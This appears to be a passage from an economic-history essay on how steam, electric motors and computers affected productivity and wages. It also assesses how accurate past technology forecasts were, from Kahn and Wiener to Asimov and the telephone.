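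If Wrigley is right, Crafts's figures understate how much coal and steam contributed to growth. On his account, growth in an organic economy should have slowed, especially with the population rising so fast. Coal and steam prevented that slowdown, an effect that growth accounting cannot measure.

### Those who saw more

Ricardo had long believed that machines benefited everyone, because they made goods cheaper and displaced workers would find other jobs. In 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* admitting that he had been wrong. He now thought machinery was often "very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

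Ricardo gave the example of an employer whose workers produce goods worth £15,000 a year. He pays them £13,000 and keeps £2,000. One year he sets half of them to build a machine, so the others produce only £7,500 of food and other necessities. He takes his usual £2,000 and has £5,500 left for the next year's wages. The machine lets him go on earning £2,000 a year, but he can pay fewer than half of his former workers. This result depends on his paying for the machine with money that would otherwise have gone to wages. Ricardo allowed that employers usually introduced machines gradually and paid for them from new savings, in which case the harm would be smaller. He also opposed any attempt to discourage machinery, since owners would only take their capital abroad.

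Other writers looked more closely at the factories. The mill owner Robert Owen warned in 1815 that the spread of manufacturing would give people a new character. Charles Babbage, the designer of mechanical computers, toured workshops for his book *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) and realised that employers could divide mental work just as they divided pin-making. The French engineer Gaspard de Prony had produced a huge set of mathematical tables this way in the 1790s. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and dozens of assistants, many of whom knew little beyond addition and subtraction, did the sums. Babbage wanted a machine to do the assistants' work. He also suggested that the tides and Iceland's hot springs might replace coal when it ran out.

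The chemist Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for factories, wrote in 1835 that the aim of every improvement in machinery was to replace skilled men with women, children or ordinary labourers. This was a fair description of much of the cotton industry. Ure also expected a new automatic spinning machine, the self-acting mule, to break the power of the spinners. But in Lancashire men kept the job of minding the mules, and at the end of the century their union was one of the strongest in Britain.

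Friedrich Engels, the son of a German mill owner, spent nearly two years in Manchester before he published *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845. He recognised the scale of the change better than almost anyone. He wrote that an industrial revolution had transformed the whole of English society, and that people were only beginning to see its historical importance. His main prediction was that English workers would soon rise up violently. They did not, and half a century later he attributed the prediction to his youthful ardour.

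The French diplomat Louis-Guillaume Otto used the phrase "industrial revolution" in a letter of 1799, before Engels did. French writers took it up in the 1820s and 1830s to compare industrial change with their own political revolution. It became common in English only after the lectures of the Oxford historian Arnold Toynbee appeared in print in 1884, more than a century after Watt's patent of 1769.

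Owen, Babbage, Ure and Engels all wrote after cotton mills had spread across Lancashire, so they were partly describing what they could already see. They were good at predicting how the changes there would extend to other trades, but less reliable about how people would respond. Ure wrongly expected new machinery to break the spinners' union, and Engels wrongly expected a revolution in England.

### Did machines hold down wages?

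Contemporaries argued about wages more than any other indirect effect. Malthus and Ricardo expected wages to stay near subsistence because any rise would lead to more children and so more workers. Karl Marx expected the same result because machines would keep replacing labour. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argues that wages behaved roughly as they predicted for some decades. By his figures, output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%.

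Allen explains both periods with one model. New machines made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the mid-nineteenth. Workers saved almost nothing, and investment came from property owners' income. While capital was scarce, its owners took most of the gains. They reinvested much of this money, and by mid-century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output. On this account, the lag in wages was a normal part of growth from new technology, and it funded the investment that later allowed wages to rise.

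Crafts disputes this with newer estimates of national income. The gap between output and wages was real, he finds, but smaller. By 1840 output per worker was 44% above its level in 1770, and real wages were 27% above theirs. He also objects to how Allen calculated labour's share of national income. A worker cares what his wages will buy, so the cost of living is the right measure for his standard of living. An employer cares what wages cost compared with the goods he sells. Food and rent were becoming dearer in comparison with British manufactures, so employers' labour costs rose faster than workers' purchasing power. Labour's share depends on those costs:

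labour's share = (money wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker.

Crafts starts from a share of 55.8% in 1800. By 1830 wages measured against the price of output had risen by 19.3% and output per worker by 9.6%, so the share was 55.8 × 1.193 ÷ 1.096 = 60.7%. The two economists' results diverge widely after 1800:

| Labour's share of national income | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% |
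| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1830 | 49.9% | 60.7% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% |

Both agree that profits took a growing share. According to Crafts, the increase came at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 22% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860.

Crafts has the stronger case on labour's share. Allen later worked from contemporary tables of incomes by social class, which put the share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. The evidence on wages is less certain. Crafts kept Allen's pessimistic wage figures to test the argument on its own terms, but other series show larger gains. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, used the pay of workers hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a labourer worked. Their series rises by 35% between 1780 and 1840. Allen had already rejected an even more optimistic series, by the economic historian Gregory Clark, as unconvincing.

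Crafts concludes that a general-purpose technology did not hold living standards down. Before 1830, steam raised annual productivity growth by only 0.02 percentage points, too little to have pushed down wages across the country. By the time it had much effect, wages were rising. Overall productivity was growing slowly, so there was little extra income to share. Meanwhile, population growth had accelerated from 0.36% a year to 1.13%. Crafts estimates that if wages had responded to population as they did in earlier centuries, this acceleration alone would have cut them by about 25% by 1820. Instead, they had risen by 12% since 1770. Allen acknowledges that other explanations include bad harvests, the wars with France and the tariffs on imported grain, but he thinks his model does well enough without them.

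None of this helped people whose trade a machine took over. Hand-loom weavers did very well at first, because spinning machines supplied them with cheap yarn. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, and their number from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then manufacturers adopted the power loom. By 1830 the weavers' pay was back at 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 were left. In the countryside, threshing machines took away the work that farm labourers relied on in winter, and in 1830 labourers across southern England began smashing the machines. During the same half-century, the number of lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, grew from 253,000 to 649,000. An average can hold steady while one group is ruined and another finds new openings, and few of the ruined weavers can have become clerks.

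### A new way of inventing

The early machines added little to growth and did not transform average pay. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essential change was the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised the rate of technical progress in the long run. Bursts of improvement in earlier centuries had usually faded, but this time people kept making improvements.

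The method combined systematic experiment with the practical skill of craftsmen. In the 1750s, for example, the engineer John Smeaton built a model waterwheel and changed the flow, height and speed of the water one at a time. He found that a wheel filled from above did about twice as much work as one that the stream pushed from below. Results like this helped water power compete with steam for so long. Scientific societies and published papers spread such findings, and Britain had plenty of clockmakers, millwrights and instrument makers who could build what an experimenter described.

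The great inventions of the Industrial Revolution were followed by a much larger number of small ones, which made the originals cheaper and more useful. Patents give some support to this idea. Half of the most important English patents granted between 1702 and 1841 dated from 1794 or earlier, but half of all English patents in that period came after 1823. Total factor productivity grew by only about 0.3% a year during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution and by 0.6% to 0.8% a year between 1830 and 1860. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, describes this as a gradual acceleration with no sudden take-off and says its causes remain controversial.

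The productivity figures fit Wrigley's and Crafts's explanations equally well, because cheap energy and better research methods became available over the same period. The energy and the methods also depended on each other, since coal was of limited use without engines, and engines improved through thousands of experiments. Having the new methods first did not guarantee Britain fast growth. Its total factor productivity grew slowly from the 1870s, while Germany and the United States caught up.

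In 1832, Babbage had come close to Crafts's view. He wrote in his final chapter that knowledge grows by "laws quite opposite to those which regulate the material world", because each discovery gives people more power to make the next. Ricardo had reasoned from farmland, where each further effort brings in less. Babbage expected each further effort in science to bring in more, though he had no figures to prove it.

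## Why did electricity take forty years to raise factory productivity?

Steam took most of a century to add much to British growth. American factories took up the electric motor faster, but the main gain still came about forty years after the first motors. Frank Sprague, a former employee of Edison's, began selling the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, gives figures that show how long the wait was:

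| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour in American factories rose by 12% in the ten years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital.

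### From one engine to a motor on every machine

A steam-driven factory usually had a single large engine. It turned iron or steel shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts carried it down to the machines. According to History News Network, owners stacked several floors around the engine, and the belts passed between floors through holes that also let fire spread.

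All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. Friction in the shafting used up between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Workers had to fill the oilers every day and shorten the belts as they stretched, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the work.

The first owners to buy large motors kept this arrangement and put a motor where the engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. This let the mill use power from a dam some distance upriver.

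In the 1890s some factories changed to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. A manager could stop one shop without stopping the rest, and a breakdown affected only one group. Buildings no longer needed holes for belts, so many owners paid less for fire insurance. Owners could also add wings at right angles to the main building, which long shafts had made difficult.

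Group drive typically saved 20–25% of the coal, and salesmen promoted this saving. But energy made up only 0.5–3% of the cost of production, so saving a quarter of it lowered the total by 0.75% at most.

The last step was unit drive, a separate motor for each machine. It saved more energy, sometimes almost doubling the efficiency of the power system at full load. But the motors needed five to seven times as much total capacity, because each had to be powerful enough for its machine's heaviest load. Equipping a factory also usually cost somewhat more than with group drive.

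The larger benefit came from removing the shafts. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less far. Overhead cranes could move through the space where the belts had been, and skylights could light the floor. Machines ran at steadier speeds, and a growing firm could extend its building without hanging new shafts. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

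Suppose wages and plant make up half of a factory's costs, and output rises by 25% while both stay the same. They then cost a fifth less per item, which lowers the total cost per item by 10%. That is over thirteen times the largest reduction possible from group drive's coal savings. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. Crocker's reports came from people who had chosen or sold electric drive, so they probably exaggerate the typical gain, but the later national figures also suggest a gain.

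### The surge of the 1920s

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, examined the 1920s more closely. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already done exceptionally well in the previous decade. A few inventions in separate industries would not produce such an even pattern, so David and Wright looked for causes that affected almost every factory.

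Electricity raised factory productivity once power had become cheap and widely available and owners were building new factories designed for unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. These factories were often on a single storey, and they could be lighter because they did not have to support heavy shafts. Output per unit of capital rose in 15 of 17 industry groups, and it rose more in the groups that had electrified further.

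The other cause was the rising price of labour. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s an hour of industrial work cost 50–70% more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to make better use of each worker, so they hired more selectively and tried harder to keep people.

Electricity was not the only cause of the surge in factory productivity in the 1920s. Ford's moving assembly line and new equipment for handling materials also spread during that decade. Both worked better in an electrified factory, but installing electric motors did not automatically lead to either.

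A comparison with Britain supports a mixed explanation. British factories electrified later than American ones but had roughly caught up by the end of the 1930s. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 0.6% a year before the First World War and by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, still far below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American employers benefited from a large supply of high-school graduates who could learn new routines, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining and nothing comparable replaced them. Britain also had an overvalued currency and had lost export markets. The contrast fits Ristuccia and Solomou's finding that the gains from electrification varied widely between countries.

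### Solow's question and David's answer

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers for decades, yet total factor productivity grew by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, down from about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966. Economists came to call this the Solow paradox.

The economic historian Paul David addressed this question in *Computer and Dynamo* by comparing the computer with the electric motor. His later article *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) distinguished three explanations that economists had offered for the apparent lack of productivity gains from computers. The statistics might not capture the gains, people might have oversold computers, or, in the explanation David favoured, the gains might be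 real but slow to arrive because so much else had to change first.

Much of the delay came because old factories were still worth running. Their owners had already paid for them, so building a new factory made sense only if it would save enough to cover the cost of construction. Many owners instead added electric motors to the mills they had. One shoe factory in Maine was still using electricity to drive its line shafts in 1962.

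Factories also had to wait for utilities to supply cheap power. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves. Ten years later, utilities powered 57% of it. They had built large stations with steam turbines and connected local networks, after political changes freed most of them from regulation by individual towns. The real price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920.

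Engineers also had to learn which motor suited which machine, and managers had to stop thinking of a factory as rows of machines under a shaft. David lists skills, forms of organisation, regulations and "new habits of mind" among the things a new general-purpose technology requires.

Like early steam engines, electric motors added little to national productivity figures while they were few, however fast they spread. David showed algebraically that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after passing the halfway point in its diffusion, which motors reached around 1919.

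He then estimated that computers provided 0.56% of the services American businesses obtained from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. When Solow made his remark, computers were therefore about as widespread as factory motors had been between 1899 and 1904, when an electrical revolution would also have been hard to find in the statistics.

The economist Jack Triplett objected that computers were becoming cheaper much faster than electricity had, so their effects should have arrived sooner. David replied that the price of computing services, including software, fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, only slightly faster than electricity's long-run fall of 7.0% a year. He also argued that price alone does not determine how soon the effects arrive, because firms still have to reorganise. His second argument is more convincing, because the first relies on estimates of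 computer prices, which depend heavily on how economists adjust for quality.

### Why each side waits for the other

The factory owner's decision to rebuild depended on motors and power supplies that other firms controlled. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg modeled this dependence. In their model, applied to electricity, better motors make it more worthwhile for the factory owner to improve his own technology, including the factory's layout, and those improvements make it more worthwhile for the motor maker to improve the motors.

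Motor makers and factory owners each receive only part of the benefit of their own work. The maker has to charge more for a motor than it costs to produce, in order to recover the cost of research. But a higher price leaves the factory owner with less to gain from redesigning the building. If the maker sold motors at cost, the owner would have the right incentive to redesign, but the maker would have no reason to do research. Users also benefit from one another's purchases. When printers buy more motors, the maker improves them, which helps textile mills too, but the printers can't charge the mills for that benefit.

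An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the two sides together gain z + T + zT, where zT is the extra benefit of having a good motor in a well-designed factory. Improving the motor costs its maker z², and improving the factory costs the owner T². If each side receives half the joint gain, their best choices are

T = (1 + z)/4 and z = (1 + T)/4.

Both equations hold only when z and T are 1/3. The joint gain is then 7/9 and the costs are 2/9, which leaves 5/9. A single firm that owned both businesses would set z and T to 1, for a gain of 3 and costs of 2, which leaves 1. Separate firms each innovate a third as much and lose almost half the possible benefit, even though both are making sensible decisions.

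Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also let the two sides take turns over time, so each has to guess what the other will do next. A computer maker that knows the speed and release date of next year's processor can begin designing for it now, while one without that information has to plan as if processors will stay the same. In the model, the worse each side is at forecasting, the less both innovate at every step, so failing to foresee changes can delay them.

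In 1901 most toolmakers still built machines for belts rather than motors, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products to electric drive. That year the engineer F. B. Duncan complained that electric drive would make no lasting progress until firms designed the motor and the tool for each other. Large power stations were cheap to run only if they had many customers, but potential customers would not convert to electricity until power was cheap. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company tried to solve this by lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering work for free.

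The model explains why such arrangements were useful, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg did not estimate how much the arrangements could have shortened the forty-year delay. Even with perfect coordination, many owners would have kept old mills that still made money.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also lower measured productivity before raising it. When a firm pays its staff to redesign a process or learn a new system, statisticians count their hours as an input. They do not count the new process or skill as output, although it may be worth as much as a machine. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) analysed this effect in *The Productivity J-Curve*, partly to find out whether AI was already causing it.

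Let Y be the output that statisticians count and I the value of the hidden investment made in a year. U is the stock of such investment from earlier years, K is ordinary capital, L is labour and A is true efficiency. Then

Y + I = A × F(K, L, U),

where F describes how much the inputs can produce together. Ordinary growth accounting leaves out both I and U. Early on, I is large and U is small, so productivity growth looks too low. Later U produces goods that statisticians do count, and productivity growth looks too high.

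Suppose an economy has a fixed number of workers and machines, which produce 100 units a year. In year 1, firms begin to reorganise. Each unit of hidden investment adds 0.2 units to output in every later year.

| Year | Hidden investment (I) | Hidden stock at start of year (U) | All output (Y + I) | Counted output (Y) | Measured productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | |
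| 1 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 95 | −5.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 101 | 91 | −4.2% |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 103 | 93 | +2.2% |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 105 | 100 | +7.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 106 | 106 | +6.0% |
| 6 | 0 | 30 | 106 | 106 | 0.0% |

Measured productivity falls by 9% in two years and then climbs to 6% above its starting point. True efficiency, A, does not change, because the extra output comes entirely from the hidden stock. People end up with 6% more goods, but this is the return on an investment that nobody recorded.

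The error in measured growth has two parts:

measured growth − true growth = s × (growth of U) − h × (growth of I − measured growth).

Here s is the share of all output that the hidden stock earns, and h is hidden investment as a share of all output. In year 3 the stock grew by 10, which added 2 units to an output of about 102, or 2.0 percentage points of growth. Hidden investment did not grow, and h was about 10/102, so the second part is 0.098 × 2.2 = 0.2 points. The two parts together account for all 2.2% of measured growth.

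Nobody can observe a company's hidden assets directly, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated them from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets are worth, the difference may reflect hidden ones. They found that a dollar of ordinary assets added about a dollar to a firm's market value, while a dollar of accumulated research spending added between about $1.50 and $2.80, depending on the estimate. For computers and software, they relied on earlier studies and assumed that every dollar came with nine dollars of hidden investment. On that basis, American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed.

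This estimate is reliable only if markets are competitive and share prices are accurate. If investors value a software company highly because it has few competitors, the method counts its monopoly profits as hidden investment.

Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for electricity. Output per unit of capital did fall until 1919 and then recover. But these figures include only recorded capital, such as the motors that owners installed alongside their old shafts, so they show part of the cost of the change. The fall had also begun by 1889, when factories had hardly any motors, so electrification cannot have caused all of it.

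### How to tell a late payoff from none

The argument that a technology needs time can excuse any technology that fails. A supporter of hydrogen fuel cells could have cited the dynamo every year for decades. David recognised this danger, and thought the history showed only that it was too soon in 1990 to be disappointed with computers, not that a surge in productivity had to follow. Firms can spend years on methods that lead nowhere, and the successes may not outweigh the waste.

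The history of electric motors suggests two ways to judge whether a new technology will raise productivity, instead of simply waiting to see. The first is to look at the firms that have gone furthest with it. By 1901, when motors supplied only about a twentieth of factory power, firms that had reorganised around them were already reporting large gains. If such firms show no benefit, waiting for the others to catch up will not help. The second is to check whether gains follow reorganisation rather than the purchase of the technology. David found that the productivity surge of the 1920s was strongly associated with fitting motors to individual machines. Studies of computers in the 1990s found unusually high returns, but most of these disappeared once economists allowed for what firms had spent on training and new ways of working.

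Supporters should be able to name the obstacle and show that it is shrinking, just as the price of electricity fell after 1902. The J-curve adds another test, which is whether counted output rises above its starting level once hidden investment levels off. If output in the example had returned to 100 in year 5 and stayed there, the 30 units of investment would have been wasted.

Computers eventually passed these tests, but only for about a decade. Measured total factor productivity grew by 1.63% a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only 0.40% a year from 2005 to 2017. Hidden investment does not explain this second slowdown. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected for it, growth fell from 2.20% to 0.71% a year, a slightly larger drop than in the official figures.

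### What engineers foresaw

In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell correctly described electricity as an excellent way to carry power from one place to another. The first customers wanted it for this purpose, but using it this way did not change the factory itself. That same year another engineer, H. C. Spaulding, proposed using electricity to distribute power inside the building. By 1895 members of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers were discussing clear headroom and small electric cranes, and one of them thought nobody yet appreciated how much work the cranes would save.

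They reached these ideas largely through experience. An engineer at the motor maker Crocker-Wheeler recalled in 1901 that the company had sold motors by promising to cut coal bills by 20–60%. Customers then found savings that nobody had promised. Someone who calculated the coal savings perfectly in 1885 would have concluded that the motor was a minor improvement. Most of the gain came from a kind of factory that, as far as Devine's sources show, no one had designed when Sprague's motor went on sale.

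Ten or twenty years later, forecasting was much easier. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn confidently predicted that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. He was right, but the change took longer than he expected. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many jobs.

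## How accurate have forecasts of technology and its effects been?

Dunn was right about electric motors and Engels was wrong about a revolution in England, but hand-picked cases like these can make past forecasters look either wise or foolish. A fairer test is to score every prediction from a defined set of sources, using a fixed rule for what counts as correct. Few researchers have done this for long-range forecasts of technology. Their results range from 14% to 76% correct, partly because they scored different subjects by different rules.

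In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions from that period with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, but predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Edison's list of 1878 had the same weakness, since it covered the phonograph's uses well but included little about their effects.

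### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts independently rate each forecast on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". About 45% of the forecasts passed, meaning that their average rating was "Okay" or better.

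Accuracy varied widely by field. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% were correct in computers and communication, compared with below about 50% in every other field. He explains that in 1967 computing and communication equipment had already been getting cheaper and more capable for years, so a forecaster could assume the trend would continue. The panel gave its highest ratings to forecasts of cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. Forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest rated.

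The economist John Kay, who came across the Hudson Institute's forecasts in 1998, noted that they also included fax machines, instant credit and banking systems, and personal pagers. They mentioned two-way pocket phones only as a remote possibility. Some of the successful forecasts required little foresight, however. Many large companies already owned computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use" of them was mostly a continuation of an existing trend.

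Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, which could mean several things. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, works out what they meant from a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations on which they offered even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought each item on the main list was more than 83% likely. Their forecasts came true about half as often as they expected.

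Muehlhauser also points out that nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same 100 items. A score of 45% would be impressive if informed people had expected 20 of them to happen, and poor if they had expected 60.

The historian Jill Lepore reread a similar book, *Toward the Year 2018*, which the Foreign Policy Association published in 1968. According to The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), she concluded that most of the machines people expected did appear, but most had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated". This is one reader's judgement and is not backed by a count, but it agrees with Wise's findings for an earlier period.

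### Why one study finds 14% and another 76%

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the best result for long-range forecasts. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements in the fields they knew, giving partial credit for forecasts that were partly right, and the average score was 0.76.

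A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti discuss, found that only 14% of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38–39% of those for shorter periods. Unlike Kott and Perconti, Fye's team counted a forecast as successful only if it missed the actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. If somebody in 1990 predicted a device for 2010, Fye's team would accept any arrival date from 2004 to 2016, while Kott and Perconti would accept any date up to 2010. If the device arrived in 1998, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye's team would count it as a failure, although most people would call it too cautious rather than wrong.

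Kott and Perconti also checked only whether a system existed, so a prototype that had passed its tests counted as a success even if no army had bought it. They turned cautious statements, such as "it is possible, if research succeeds", into definite predictions, which probably made some forecasters look bolder than they were. Some of the statements described technology that nearly existed already. One was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, but the V-22 Osprey, a military transport with tilting rotors, had first flown in 1989.

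The score also depended on what counted as a success. It rises from 76% to 81% if every statement that was at least half right counts, and to 89% if a statement needs only to have pointed to a line of research that was still active and promising.

The differences between subjects are more informative than the total. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar difference with different forecasters, different judges and a different period. Forecasts about weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50, but that figure is a little unfair because at least two of the nine forecasts had to be wrong. The nine include a forecast that aircraft would carry powerful lasers and another that they would not, and a similar pair about electromagnetic guns.

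Kott and Perconti deliberately left out the effects of technologies. An army may not learn how a weapon changes warfare until a war breaks out, and whether it buys the weapon depends on politics. They recommend that other researchers do the same and score whether a technology is ready, because judges can do this more easily and objectively. That is good advice for comparing studies, but it means that the most favourable results come from forecasts of readiness, which are the easiest to check.

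They also acknowledge that their method leaves out technologies that nobody predicted. A forecaster who named ten machines in 1900 would score 100% if engineers later built all ten, even if he had missed the aeroplane, antibiotics and the computer.

### How much harder are effects?

Arb Research, a consultancy, scored predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and produced separate figures for technologies and their effects. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he commissioned the work to test people who thought about the future but were famous for something else. Arb therefore ignored the writers' fiction and searched 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction. It noted whether each prediction concerned what technology could do or how it would interact with the economy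 or culture.

The table gives the predictions made at least 30 years ahead, except for 69 that Arb found ambiguous. The figures for effects are Karnofsky's totals minus his figures for technology.

| Writer | Right about technology | Right about economic or cultural effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
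| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers predicted effects less accurately than technology. If the predictions were independent, chance would produce an overall gap this large only about once in 500 tries. The evidence is weaker than that because the predictions are not independent. One wrong idea about space travel, for example, could lead a writer to make a dozen wrong predictions.

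Some of Asimov's correct predictions were specific. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 people would use a telephone's screen to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend behind it. Of the predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well as a thoughtful person might at something they had not worked hard on.

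The gap between the two columns does not prove that people reason badly about effects. A predicted effect can fail to occur because people respond differently than the forecaster expected, or because the technology never arrives. If every predicted effect had required a new technology, and those technologies had arrived 51% of the time, the writers would have been right about 0.35 / 0.51 = 69% of the effects that could have happened. The real figure must be different, since some of the predictions concerned technologies that already existed. To measure how well people reason about effects alone, a researcher has to start with a technology that did spread.

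### What people expected of the telephone

For his 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone*, the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his students collected what people wrote between 1876 and the Second World War about the telephone's social effects, and compared it with what happened.

The better forecasters were mostly the people who built the business. In 1878, when most telephones still joined just two places, Alexander Graham Bell wrote to investors in London about a much larger system, almost exactly the one telephone companies later built. He compared it to the gas and water mains under every large city, with branch pipes to each building. Telephone wires could run in the same way from homes, shops and factories to a central office, where staff would connect any two of them. Later, he thought, other wires would join the central offices of different cities.

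Pool attributed such successes to a combination of technical and market analysis. Bell and the managers who followed him had to ask what the equipment could do and who would pay for it, and they lost money if they were wrong. Other writers had no such discipline. The forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from telephone engineers or the police. Both police forces and illegal bookmakers found telephones useful. Historians and social scientists made hardly any important forecasts, although social change was their subject.

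Bell's successful forecast was also about the easier part of the problem, the network and its direct use. He said much less about how cities or families would change. Other people tried to predict such indirect effects. Elon University lists several expectations that Pool recorded: the telephone would strengthen democracy, help grassroots organisers, change how armies fight, move people out of cities and make working arrangements more flexible.

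The prediction about cities shows why such claims are hard to score. People did move to the suburbs, and the telephone made it easier to live far from friends and shops, but cars and cheap land also drew them there. The telephone also helped to pack offices closer together. John Carty, the chief engineer of AT&T, argued in 1908 that skyscrapers would be impractical without it, because the lifts needed for messengers would leave too little room for offices. A judge could therefore mark the forecast right or wrong, depending on whether they looked at homes or offices. Pool himself wrote that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction", according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*.

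Many people expected the telephone to carry entertainment, as Bellamy did in his novel, and for a time it did. In 1893 Theodore Puskas founded a telephone newspaper in Hungary that sent news, stock prices, concerts and lectures to its subscribers, who eventually numbered more than six thousand. Radio later made the service pointless. The forecasters were right that people would want news and music at home at the turn of a switch, but wrong that the telephone would be the machine to supply them.

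A more systematic attempt turned out worse. In 1946 William Ogburn, the leading American sociologist of social change, tried to trace the effects of aviation on 21 areas of life, including religion, crime and farming. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* quotes the sociologist Daniel Bell's account of how Ogburn reasoned about population. Ogburn argued that because families had put off having children to afford a car, some would have fewer children to afford an aeroplane, and the birth rate would fall slightly. Even if he was right about cars, his conclusion depended on families buying aeroplanes, and few ever did because they could buy a seat on an airliner instead.

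### How scoring changes the result

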